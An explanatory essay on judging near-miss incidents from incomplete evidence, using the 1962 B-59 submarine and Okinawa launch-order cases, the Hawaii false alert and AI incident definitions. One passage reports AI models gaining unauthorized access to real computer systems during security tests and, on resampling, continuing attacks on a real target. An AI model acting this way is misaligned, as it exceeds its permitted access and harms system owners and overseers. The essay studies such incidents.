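# How to assess AI near-miss incidents when the evidence is partial

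## What a near miss is and why its record is incomplete

A near miss is an event that could have caused a given harm but did not. Aviation authorities investigate near misses, historians of nuclear weapons have argued over them for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have begun to collect them. All three groups work from accounts that may change.

A false alarm in Hawaii shows how much one new source can change the account of an incident. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, the state's Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to mobile phones and television stations. Governor David Ige said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button", as Fortune (2018) reported the next day. On January 30 the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of broadcasting and telephones, gave a different account, based partly on a written statement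 by the worker who had sent the alert. A supervisor had begun an unannounced drill by playing a recording that opened and closed with the word "exercise" but also contained the phrase "this is not a drill". The worker reported that he heard only that phrase, believed the attack was real and sent the alert on purpose. According to CBS News' *Hawaii Worker Sent False Missile Alert Thinking It Was Real*, this was the first indication that anyone had sent it deliberately.

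Both accounts gave the same time, the same wording of the alert and the same 38 minutes before a correction went out over the same system. Only the cause changed, but the remedy depended on the cause. The software had asked the worker, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" That question can catch an accidental click, but it doesn't stop a worker who means to send the alert. WABE's *Worker Who Sent Hawaii False Alert Thought Missile Attack Was Imminent* lists the agency's new rules, which require two officers to validate every alert and supervisors to have advance notice of every drill. These rules fit the second account better than the first.

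### Near miss, incident, hazard and barrier

An incident is an event in which harm occurred. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not any event has followed from it. Hawaii had one before January 13, since a single person could send a missile alert to the whole state and there was no procedure for recalling a false one. A barrier is anything that can stop a chain of events before harm occurs, such as a device, a rule, a person's decision or a monitoring system. The confirmation question was a weak barrier.

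The word "given" in the definition of a near miss matters because one event can cause a small harm and narrowly miss a larger one. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct amount of a painkiller, in four doses. A nurse gives the first dose, sees the patient grow drowsy, checks the chart and stops. The patient is ill for a day. This was an incident if the harm in question is illness, but a near miss if it is death, with the nurse as the barrier. A hospital that files the event only as a "minor incident" loses the record of the near miss, which is the part it most needs to learn from.

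*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of trial criteria to ten real AI incidents, including a database left exposed on a platform for AI agents. On a scale that runs up to five, the paper scored the harm that occurred at two to three and the harm an attacker could have caused at four to five.

Official definitions draw the line between incidents and near misses in different places. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) was published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose terms many others have borrowed. It reserves "AI incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and this category includes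 near misses. The paper also defines a serious incident, which covers death, and a serious hazard, which covers the plausible threat of death. The hospital's overdose would therefore be both an incident, because it caused illness, and a serious hazard, because it could plausibly have caused death. One drawback is that "hazard" covers both conditions and events, so a badly configured server that nobody has touched can get the same label as an attack that somebody stopped at the last step.

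*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps those definitions and lists 29 items that an incident report could contain. The OECD then asked the joint AI committee of two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), to turn the framework into an international standard. According to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the draft's editor, Michael Garris, the committee's working draft defines an AI incident differently, as an event "that results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. The wording is not final. ISO lists the standard as under development, and Garris gives October 2027 as the target date.

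The difference affects any count. If the nurse had caught the error before the first dose, the hospital would have had no incident under the OECD's definition and one under the draft standard's. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, is broader still. Its editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to their guide as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so an entry may be unconfirmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with those in recent laws, which mostly require actual harm, and lists the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an unsolved problem. Requiring reporters to name the harm removes much of that problem, because the boundary is then definite for each harm.

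### Three questions

On January 25, 1995, Russian early-warning radars detected a rocket carrying scientific instruments that had taken off from Norway. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* describes an alarm that seems to have travelled all the way up the chain of command before the military recognized the rocket as harmless. Specialists agree on that outline but on little else. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* cites both Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces who thinks people have seriously exaggerated the danger, and an American expert who wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake". The Russian military insisted that its system had worked as it should and stopped the alarm at the right moment, while many outsiders took the same alarm as proof that nuclear forces are dangerous to operate at all.

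These disagreements concern three separate questions: whether the event happened as described, how close it came to the named harm, and what it implies about the underlying risk. Here, underlying risk means how often such events occur and how often they can be expected to end badly.

What happened, how close it came to harm, and the underlying risk each require different evidence. Logs and witnesses can establish that a radar picked up a rocket. Closeness is the probability that the named harm would have followed from the point the event had reached. Judging it requires knowing which barriers were still in place and how likely each was to hold, and logs can't record that judgment because it concerns things that did not happen. The underlying risk also depends on exposure, the number of occasions on which the event could have happened, so one false alarm in forty years of radar watch implies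 a different risk from one a month.

People often use the answer to one question about an event to answer another. An event can seem like a close call just because it is well documented, and a critic who finds one false detail may dismiss a danger that was real. In Hawaii, the new account didn't change how much harm was done, since just as many people had panicked, but it did change the assessment of what could happen next. A worker who clicks the wrong item is a problem for the menu's designer, but one who follows training in response to a misleading message could do the same in the next drill.

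### Why the record is partial

Secrecy is the most obvious reason the record is incomplete. PONARS Eurasia noted that ten years after the Norwegian rocket incident, Russia had never officially disclosed the details of what followed the rocket's detection. The argument about how close the incident came to disaster depends on those details.

Records can also exist without anyone reading them. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, each the stored record of an AI system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and actions in one run. The search had missed a batch, and in August, while putting files together for an outside investigator, Anthropic found a fourth case whose record had been in storage since January.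 It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Automated monitoring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. They add that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and that the signs of one event may be split among a model's developer, a cloud provider and the firm that built the final product. Each of the three may see too few signs to notice that anything happened.

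Those who do know what happened usually have a stake in how the story sounds. Hawaii's officials were explaining a failure of their own agency, and DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018) notes that the FCC's finding contradicted their claims. The worker had a stake too, since writing "I believed it was real" looks better than writing "I clicked the wrong line". A statement from someone with a stake may still be true, but it needs support from someone without the same stake.

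The record is also incomplete because usually nobody has to investigate a disaster that did not occur. Aviation is an exception, with international rules that require inquiries into near misses under a no-blame principle. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses, and Gomez and colleagues found that the main European and Californian reporting rules mostly take effect only after harm. The Hawaiian alert drew a federal investigation because it had caused what the FCC's Lisa Fowlkes called "widespread panic" in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018). If the worker had answered "no" to the confirmation question, the agency might have gone on using the same recording, and outsiders would probably never have heard of the incident. The near misses on record are therefore skewed toward events that also did some visible harm or that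 somebody later had a reason to talk about.

Even a public record can stop being updated too early. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a database that draws only on news reports and, by the OECD's own account, probably captures only a subset of events. Language models label the articles, and an event is classified as a hazard if most of the articles about it are labeled "hazard". The software adds new articles to an event for four days, after which it is likely to file further coverage as a separate event. The FCC's account of the Hawaiian alert came seventeen days after the alarm, so a database built this way would probably have kept the explanation that someone pressed the wrong button and filed the correction as a separate event.

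### Kinds of source

Historians face the same difficulties. They separate contemporaneous records, which are documents, logs or recordings made during an event or soon after it, from retrospective testimony, which a participant gives later from memory. The text on people's phones in Hawaii is a contemporaneous record, so the wording of the alert is not in dispute. Testimony given years afterwards is weaker, because memory fades and absorbs what the witness has since read or heard. An early date protects against these problems but few others, and the explanation the governor gave within a day was later rejected.

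The worker heard the recording firsthand, but the FCC never got to question the worker before its January presentation. It had the worker's written statement secondhand, "as relayed to the Bureau by the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency" (quoted in NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*). James Wiley, an FCC attorney, told the commissioners that the investigators therefore could not fully judge whether the worker had truly believed there was an attack. Wiley noted that the worker correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill", but this is weak evidence of that belief, since a worker who took the message for an exercise would have heard the same words.

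Sources are independent if they did not get their accounts from one another or from a common origin. Otherwise they are derived, and citing more of them adds no evidence. CBS News, DW and WABE all reported that the worker had believed the attack was real, but all three got this from the FCC, which got it from the agency, which got it from the worker, so they count as one source on this point. The other officers in the room heard the recording themselves and reported knowing that it was a drill. Their accounts are a better check on what the recording contained, though not on what a colleague believed. Doubts also tend to be left out as a claim is repeated. The FCC's final report, in the passage quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, states the worker's belief as fact, and a reader of that passage cannot tell whether the investigators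 had new evidence or had just stopped qualifying the old.

### Why compare AI with nuclear history

Nuclear weapons offer the longest record of near misses for a full-scale disaster that has never happened. Only two nuclear bombs have been used in war, both in 1945, so estimates of the risk have to rely on close calls. Researchers have also had decades to correct one another. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* draws on declassified documents, testimonies and interviews to argue that the world has been lucky, and that individuals who disobeyed protocol have several times "saved the day". Scouras is more guarded in *Reflections*. He writes that the known facts are few and may be biased, and that historians often read them differently, so he wants researchers to revisit old cases whenever new sources appear. He calls the study of close calls a necessary but incomplete and uncertain guide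 to the future. Researchers who study AI near misses are at the start of the same process, and most of their cases are only months old.

Unlike the Russian commanders of 1995, an AI model can be put back at the same decision to see whether it would act the same way again. Researchers run the model from a chosen point in a stored transcript and count how often it repeats the action, a method called resampling. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model broke off its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, which looks like a barrier that worked. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the runs, and the company concluded that the original outcome may have been luck. Resampling repeats only the model's side of the event, not the response of the people and systems outside, and it requires that somebody kept both the transcript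 and the model.

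## The Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962

On October 27, 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface in the Sargasso Sea, about 300 miles from Bermuda. The United States was blockading Cuba to keep Soviet nuclear missiles off the island. The Americans hunting B-59 did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

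In the best-known version of what happened next, B-59 could fire the torpedo only if three officers agreed. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov refused. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) adds that two approvals would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard as chief of staff of the submarine's brigade. The story spread after a conference in Havana in October 2002. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, whose research group organized the conference, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

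The published account that this story grew from does not include a vote. The men who have described the episode also disagree about where it happened and what the captain ordered.

### The mission and the signal

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia on October 1 for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one nuclear torpedo with a 15-kiloton warhead, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy planned to drop practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal submerged submarines to surface and identify themselves. The State Department sent Moscow a description of the signal.

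It is unclear whether the captains received the description of the signal. The National Security Archive (2012), Blanton's research group at George Washington University, reports that they denied it in interviews. But a chronology from the same archive says the submarines received the description on October 25, citing *October Fury*, a 2002 book by the retired US Navy captain Peter Huchthausen. The answer affects any judgment of how close the event came to disaster, because a captain who knew the signal had less reason to take the explosions for an attack.

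### The witnesses in the order they spoke

The submarine commanders drafted a report in December 1962 for a debriefing in Moscow. It stresses the strength of the American forces and claims that a torpedo missed another of the submarines, B-36, but it mentions no incident on B-59. The National Security Archive (2022) thinks that Arkhipov probably wrote the text, and that the commanders left the incident out to keep it secret. They had reason to report American aggression, which helped to explain why three of the four submarines had failed to stay hidden, and to omit a captain's loss of control over a nuclear weapon, which could have ended careers. But the report would also mention no incident if none had happened, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

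The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published the first public account in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in mid-1995. He had interviewed Vadim Orlov, who in 1962 was a 25-year-old officer in charge of B-59's radio-intercept group. Orlov was aboard and could have heard the captain inside the submarine, but he was not on the conning tower, the raised structure where officers stand when the boat is on the surface.

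Arkhipov was on the tower next to Savitsky, the captain. He answered the article at a conference in Moscow in October 1997, in his only known public statement about B-59. Savitsky had already died, and though later accounts put a signals officer on the tower too, none of them quotes him. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov (1997) describes the moments after the submarine surfaced. Aircraft passed 20 to 30 meters above the tower, shone searchlights into the officers' eyes and fired more than 300 shells. Arkhipov said that Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive at the first burst, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or past them. According to Arkhipov, Savitsky didn't order the dive because the light had blinded him and he "physically could not give any orders".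 By the time he could see again, it was clear that the fire was passing alongside.

Arkhipov had reasons to be discreet. He called the 1995 article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces, and he used the word "nuclear" only when quoting its headline. In explaining when a captain could use his weapons, he cited the rule for conventional ones. The National Security Archive reads the talk as an implicit confirmation that Savitsky came close to using the nuclear torpedo. It would be odd to describe the hypothetical dive so exactly if nobody had feared it. Taken literally, though, the talk is a denial, and Arkhipov is the only man who both stood beside the captain and left a statement.

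Orlov's fuller account, *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, appeared in a book that Mozgovoi published in 2002. Orlov describes about four hours of explosions while the boat was still submerged, which felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody beat it with a sledgehammer. He recalls that the batteries were almost flat, the compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting in air thick with carbon dioxide. By his account, after one especially strong blast Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff by radio, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to prepare it. Orlov remembered Savitsky screaming, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

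Arkhipov's role grew as others retold the incident. In Orlov's published account, the captain calms himself, and Arkhipov is one of two officers he consults. Burr and Blanton (2002) wrote in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Arkhipov calmed the captain down. In the Lawrence Journal-World, only a third officer's intervention prevented an attack, and in The National Interest, Maslennikov had agreed to the order before Arkhipov argued against it. Orlov may have given Arkhipov a larger role when he spoke at the Havana conference, but his published account does not say that Maslennikov wanted to fire or that Arkhipov refused.

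Burr and Blanton also recorded two doubts that the popular version leaves out. The other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov himself thought an accident, with exhausted men handling failing machinery, was a greater danger than a deliberate launch. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, cautions that both of the 2002 books depend on memories forty years old and contain far-fetched passages.

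Ryurik Ketov gave a different account in July 2012 to Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the National Security Archive's Russian programs. Ketov had commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, so his account is secondhand, and he gave it fifty years later. According to the Archive's summary, he said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. Savitsky thought the aircraft were attacking, called for an urgent dive and told his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He could not get down the narrow stairway because the signals officer and his equipment were blocking it. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called him back. Ketov was one of the commanders who had kept the episode quiet for decades, and his version reflects well on the brigade, since American provocation causes the danger and a Soviet officer ends it.

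Two more B-59 officers, Anatoly Leonenko, who was in charge of the torpedo department, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator, left recollections in a Russian collection edited by an admiral. The historian Serhii Plokhy used both in his book *Nuclear Folly*. Peace News, a pacifist newspaper, summarized the book's account when it corrected its own earlier telling of the Arkhipov story. In this version, Savitsky gave the order twice, first under water, as Orlov said, and again after the aircraft's pass, when he went down to the control room and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo for firing at the destroyer *Cony*. The signals officer, coming down behind him, got stuck in the tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, who was still above, saw the *Cony* flashing an apology and shouted down to stop the preparations. Leonenko was well placed to know what orders reached the torpedoes, but neither he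 nor Mikhailov was on the tower to see what Arkhipov saw.

### Where the versions differ

| Account | Submerged or surfaced | What Savitsky ordered | Did the order reach the torpedo officer? | Whose consent he needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular version | Submerged | Launch of the nuclear torpedo | Unclear | Maslennikov's and Arkhipov's |
| Arkhipov, 1997 | Surfaced | Nothing | There was no order | No mention of nuclear weapons |
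| Orlov, 2002 | Submerged | Preparation of the torpedo | Yes, in person | No rule given; he consulted two officers |
| Ketov, 2012 | Surfaced | A dive and preparation of the torpedo | No | No rule given |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Both | Preparation, twice | Preparations had started | No rule given |

Orlov and Ketov may be describing different moments. If Savitsky gave one order under water and another on the surface, both accounts can be true, and Peace News takes roughly this view. But the combined story is more dramatic than what most of the witnesses described. Orlov was aboard the whole time, yet he described only one order in his published account, and Arkhipov described none in his talk.

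The accounts of an order after surfacing are also less independent than they look. Ketov was not on the boat, so he must have learned about the blocked stairway from somebody else, perhaps Leonenko or Arkhipov. The brigade's veterans attended the same conferences and could compare memories. Until Ketov's source is known, his account adds little to Leonenko's. The two also conflict, because Ketov says Savitsky was stuck above the signals officer and Leonenko says Savitsky was already below. Leonenko is the better witness because he was on board.

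The National Security Archive writes that Orlov, Ketov, Leonenko and Mikhailov all confirm that Savitsky called for the torpedo to be launched. In the detailed versions of their accounts, however, he orders it to be made ready, which a captain may do without having decided to fire. Burr and Blanton retell a similar case from Huchthausen's book. While American destroyers were dropping charges on the submarine B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. He did it to impress the political officer, and afterwards told his subordinates that he had no intention of using the weapon "because we would go up with it if we did".

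The claim about three votes depends on the rules for using the torpedo, which the sources describe in incompatible ways. According to Mozgovoi's book, using it required a special order from the minister of defense. In Huchthausen's account, an admiral tells the captains that they may use the weapon if the Americans attack them. Drent finds this scene less credible, partly because it rests on invented dialogue. The National Security Archive describes spoken instructions to fire if an American attack broke through the hull. In a news report on the National Security Archive's website (2022), Savranskaya says that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order. Huchthausen writes that the officer guarding the weapon on B-130 told Shumkov that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters.

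These statements could all be partly right if the written orders, the spoken instructions and the procedure on board differed. The popular version depends on a rule that Savitsky could fire without Moscow's permission but not without Arkhipov's. No document published so far establishes that rule. If Arkhipov did stop the captain, he may have persuaded him as a trusted senior officer who had seen the signal lamp, without holding a formal veto.

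### Checking Soviet memories against American logs

American sailors kept records that night as events happened. They did not know about the nuclear torpedo, so they had no reason to slant their entries to support or undercut a story about it. The U.S. Navy's *Deck Log Book of the U.S.S. Beale* (1962) records that the destroyer dropped five hand grenades at 16:59 to challenge the submarine, got no response, and tried again by sonar at 17:10. The National Security Archive chronology, which draws on the log of the *Cony*, lists five more grenades at 17:29. B-59 surfaced at 20:50. Aircraft began illuminating and photographing it two minutes later, and at 22:00 the *Beale* began a close pass at 500 yards with its searchlights on.

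These times support the Soviet accounts of events outside the submarine. Orlov remembered about four hours of bombardment, and the log records 3 hours and 51 minutes between the first grenades and the surfacing. The log also shows that searchlights came on almost immediately after the submarine surfaced, as Arkhipov said.

The destroyer's log does not mention the 300 shells in his account. A log might leave out what an aircraft did, but it seems unlikely to omit cannon fire beside a Soviet submarine. Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis* gives a possible explanation from Gary Slaughter, the communications officer of the *Cony*. He remembers a patrol plane dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs, with loud bangs and blinding flashes. Men who had just come up from a dark submarine could have mistaken these for gunfire.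 But Leonenko also remembered gunfire, and Plokhy's account includes both tracer bullets and flares, so the log does not settle whether the plane fired.

Slaughter is a useful witness to what happened outside the submarine. He was on the *Cony*'s bridge, handled the exchange by signal lamp and watched B-59 swing its bow tubes toward his ship. He also remembers sending the apology that appears in Leonenko's version. But he told nobody for forty years, until Huchthausen approached him, and what he writes about events inside B-59 comes from the Soviet accounts, including the words he attributes to Savitsky. He gives Savitsky's first name as Vitali, as does the chronology in an entry that cites Huchthausen, but Orlov, who served under Savitsky, calls him Valentin. The shared error suggests a shared source. Slaughter also takes some credit for preventing a nuclear exchange, so he has an interest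 in the apology being believed.

The timing of the pass is also unclear. Slaughter puts the plane's flashes after an hour of calm, but the *Beale*'s log records aircraft operating within two minutes of the surfacing. The planes may have made several runs, since Arkhipov counted twelve. At 21:48, about an hour after the surfacing, the *Beale* moved to a higher state of readiness. That could reflect the alarm Slaughter describes, although the close pass twelve minutes later is a more ordinary explanation.

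A log can be incomplete even when every entry is true. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the *Beale*, told the Havana conference that he and his crew resented having to use only practice charges. According to the news report that the National Security Archive posted, they pushed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart deep under water, so that the grenades went off next to the hull. The log records only "5 hand grenades". Peterson supplied the missing detail from memory forty years later, but he had little reason to invent it, since it reflects badly on him. His account also makes Orlov's comparison of the explosions to sledgehammer blows easier to believe.

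Researchers can check Soviet accounts against American logs only for what happened outside the submarine, including the times, distances, lights and explosions. A Soviet witness who gets these right deserves somewhat more trust about the rest, but the logs can't confirm what Savitsky said to his officers.

### How close it came

Parts of the story are well supported. A Soviet report of September 25, 1962, includes the plan to give each submarine one nuclear torpedo. American records confirm the harassment. Every witness aboard describes a captain under severe strain, even Arkhipov, who was trying to protect the navy's reputation.

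Savitsky probably ordered the torpedo prepared while B-59 was submerged. Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov, who were all aboard, report this order, but Savitsky's fellow commanders doubted it, and Orlov's famous account may have influenced the other two. The order after surfacing is less certain, and the story of Arkhipov calling the captain back comes from men who were below deck or on another submarine. None of these witnesses supports the story of a vote.

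Whether this was the closest approach to nuclear war depends partly on which harm is meant, since a nuclear explosion at sea is a smaller harm than a general nuclear war and could have happened without one. The case for calling it the closest is that so few barriers were left. Savitsky had the weapon aboard, no contact with Moscow and some reason to believe that war had begun. In the fullest account, he was stopped by a blocked stairway and a colleague who was aboard only because the brigade had spread its staff across the four boats. The target would have been a US task group, on the same day that Soviet forces had shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. Burr and Blanton expected a nuclear response to any nuclear torpedo, and American carriers had nuclear depth charges ready.

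The opposing case is that much still had to go wrong. In the witness accounts that go into detail, Savitsky ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, not to launch it. A special officer guarded the warhead and may have needed permission from Moscow to arm it. Slaughter remembers the *Cony* as about 200 feet away, close enough that the explosion would have killed everyone on B-59 too. Savitsky had shouted about dying under water, but he might have reconsidered with the hatches open and fresh air coming in. Both governments also wanted to avoid a war, so one explosion would not have made a general nuclear exchange certain. Calling the incident the "closest" also requires equally careful judgments about other events, including a disputed report of a launch order on Okinawa the same weekend.

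The opposing case is stronger when it disputes the word "closest", because the evidence is too thin to support that claim. But an order to ready a nuclear weapon, given by an exhausted captain who could not reach his superiors, would be a serious near miss for nuclear use even if nobody voted and Arkhipov said very little. The likelihood of a launch after such an order depends mainly on the rules for firing the weapon and on what the torpedo crew had already done.

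The records that could answer those questions are in Russia. In 2022 the National Security Archive noted that documents on Operation Kama, the navy's name for the submarine deployment, were still classified. If they survive, the most useful would be B-59's log, the written instructions for the nuclear torpedo, any report by the officer who guarded it, and the minutes of the Moscow debriefing. If the instructions required a code or an order from the minister, the episode was much less dangerous than its reputation suggests. A log entry showing that the crew had loaded the torpedo and opened the tube would mean the episode was more dangerous than Orlov described.

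## The reported missile launch order on Okinawa in 1962

Several witnesses from B-59 contradict one another about its crisis, but the reported launch order on Okinawa that same weekend has only one named witness, the former US Air Force missile mechanic John Bordne. He says that before dawn on October 28, 1962, missile crews received an apparently valid order to launch nuclear weapons, and that his captain, William Bassett, stopped them from launching.

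The setting is undisputed. The United States ruled Okinawa until 1972 and kept nuclear weapons there, including Mace B cruise missiles. These were pilotless jets, each with a warhead about 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Bordne served at an underground launch site at Bolo Point, where his crew looked after four of the missiles.

### What Bordne says happened

The fullest published version is *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Tovish, who ran a campaign for Mayors for Peace, an international network of cities, based the article on a three-hour interview, a chapter of Bordne's unpublished memoir and more than 50 emails.

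In this account, the operations center at Kadena Air Base radioed the launch sites in the middle of each shift with a time check, a weather report and a string of code. Normally the code did not match the one the crews held. That night the first two parts of the code matched, which allowed Bassett to open a pouch, and the third part matched a code inside it. The pouch also held launch keys and a list of targets.

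Bassett doubted the order for two reasons. A launch order was supposed to come only at DEFCON 1, the highest of five US alert levels, but Bordne remembers that the crews were still at DEFCON 2. Also, three of the crew's four targets were outside Russia. Bassett kept the doors over those three missiles shut, opened the fourth door slightly and asked Kadena to repeat the message, pretending it had been unclear. Kadena repeated the order unchanged.

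At another site, a lieutenant whose targets were all in Russia told his crew to launch. Bassett ordered a second officer there to send two armed men to shoot the lieutenant if he went ahead without further authority. Bassett then phoned the major at Kadena and demanded either DEFCON 1 or an order to stand down. The major sent the stand-down order. Bordne adds that the Air Force held an inquest and court-martialed the major.

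Bordne heard only Bassett's side of the telephone calls, so he knows about the lieutenant secondhand. Tovish points this out and concedes that the account is "not definitively confirmed" and should not have to rest on one man's testimony.

### How the story developed

Tovish writes that the men kept silent for more than fifty years, but Bordne had told at least one person earlier. George Mindling, who maintained Mace missiles in West Germany, heard the story in 2006 or 2007 while co-writing a history of them. He could not corroborate it and left it out of the book, published in 2008. In his January 2016 rebuttal in *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025), he recalls that the version he heard included an order to launch but not the threat to shoot the lieutenant or the partly opened door. His recollection supports Bordne in one respect, because it shows that Bordne did not make up the launch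 order for the writers who interviewed him in 2014 and 2015.

*Seconds Away From Midnight* (Mitchell, 2012) is harder to reconcile with the claim. For the article, Mitchell interviewed Bordne and two other Mace veterans, Bill Horn and Larry Havemann, about the crisis on Okinawa. All three described their fear. Horn described waiting for a launch order by telephone, but Mitchell writes that "the telephone stayed silent". Bordne came closest to hinting at such an order when he said that he and his colleagues had shown "restraint and clear judgment".

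Bordne (2015) offered an explanation in a May 2015 appeal for witnesses, saying that he and the others had given only their "unclassified memories" in 2012 and that the Air Force had since approved his whole memoir for printing, to his surprise. This is less convincing because he had already offered the story of the launch order to Mindling for a book. The approval also adds little support, because security reviewers look for secrets and don't check whether a story is true.

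The Japanese news agency Kyodo published the claim in March 2015, in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015). Kyodo left out what Bordne had gathered from the telephone calls, including the part about the armed men. Tovish's article added that material in October. Three days later, Bordne spoke at an event at the United Nations that Mayors for Peace had helped organize. The same day, The Intercept presented the claim as fact in its headline, *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015).

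Later writers also left out the warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* tells the story but cautions that "we cannot yet be sure whether it occurred", as *My review of Tom Chivers' review of Toby Ord's The Precipice* points out. *How close is humanity to destroying itself?* (Chivers, 2020) retold it from Ord's book without that caution. The summary of *Training and Deployment of America's Nuclear Cold Warriors in Asia*, a collection of veterans' recollections, mentions the erroneous launch order as an established event. The contributors served in an Army unit, not in the Air Force's missile crews, so this is not new testimony from those crews.

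### What Kyodo's other veterans add

Kyodo's headline refers to "veterans" in the plural, and the report quotes or mentions four, but only Bordne describes the order. Horn and Havemann talk about the mood during the crisis, and Ota states that they had no direct knowledge of the order.

The fourth is an anonymous veteran of Okinawa who, according to Ota, "confirmed" what Bordne said. Ota does not give the man's unit or job, or explain how he knew. If the veteran was in a launch center that night and spoke before hearing Bordne's version, he is a second witness and the claim is much stronger, but if he learned of the order from Bordne or from barracks talk, he adds almost nothing. Ota later told the Bulletin that he had "100 percent confidence" in his own story despite "many missing pieces", and he declined to identify the man. Outsiders can't count the veteran as an independent source until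 somebody establishes how he knew.

Bordne's appeal also made it harder to find an independent witness. He asked veterans who remembered the false launch order to write to him, but the same message described the order and linked to press coverage, so anyone who replied would already have known the story.

### The veterans who deny it

In December 2015 a group of men from Bordne's squadron contacted *Stars and Stripes*, a US military newspaper, to say that his claims were false. The reporter, Travis Tritten, then wrote to Joe Perkins, who directed an association of tactical missile veterans. In the emails between Perkins and Tritten (2015), Tritten mentions four missile veterans who told him the launch order "could not have happened", and a day later "six or so" who thought the story was false. He asked Perkins whether other members found it plausible, so he was looking for support as well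 as denials. His article, "Cold War Missileers Refute Okinawa Near-launch", came out on December 23.

The critics best placed to know what happened are the men who served in the squadron in 1962. But they contacted the newspaper because they already disagreed, so they are not a fair sample of the squadron. Their denials are also much stronger evidence if they were on duty that night, because a man asleep in the barracks could know only that he had heard no rumor. Tritten's emails do not establish whether they were on duty.

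The other critics had less direct knowledge of the events. Perkins had worked on different missile systems and had heard nothing about the incident, not "even rumors". He also objected that the story harmed fellow airmen, which gave him a reason to want it to be false. Mindling was in Germany from January 1962. When he asked about the story at a reunion in October 2015, none of the members of Bordne's missile group who were there had heard of it. Mindling's main source on procedure is Carlo Croce, a Mace launch officer who served at Kadena only from May 1965 to December 1966.

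Secrecy could explain part of this silence. In 1959 soldiers at Naha, also on Okinawa, accidentally fired a nuclear-armed anti-aircraft missile, which killed two men and threw its warhead into the sea without a nuclear explosion. According to Ryukyu Shimpo's *US Army veteran gives interview on 1959 Naha accidental nuke missile firing* (2017), the unit's daily records describe the following days as normal, and the military ordered those involved not to talk. An unremarkable log from October 1962 would therefore not refute Bordne's account.

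But several men from the unit at Naha eventually described the accident under their own names. Deaths are harder to hide than a cancelled order, but Bordne's story also has many potential witnesses. He describes eight crews of seven men, or 56 people, and Bolo Point alone would have had 14. The staff at Kadena and everyone involved in the inquest and the court-martial would also have known. Secrecy is a good explanation for their silence in 1962, but a weaker one for 2015, when the Air Force had cleared the story and Bordne was publicly asking for help, yet no other named crew member seems to have supported him. Secrecy also doesn't explain why men from his squadron volunteered a denial, unless they still felt bound to protect the secret.

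### Testing the incidental details

When nobody can check the central event, investigators can check the details around it. An error in a detail matters most if the event could not have happened without that detail, or if the witness was very unlikely to get it wrong. Correct details are weaker evidence than they seem, because Bordne worked at Bolo Point and could describe the routine there accurately whether or not a launch order ever came.

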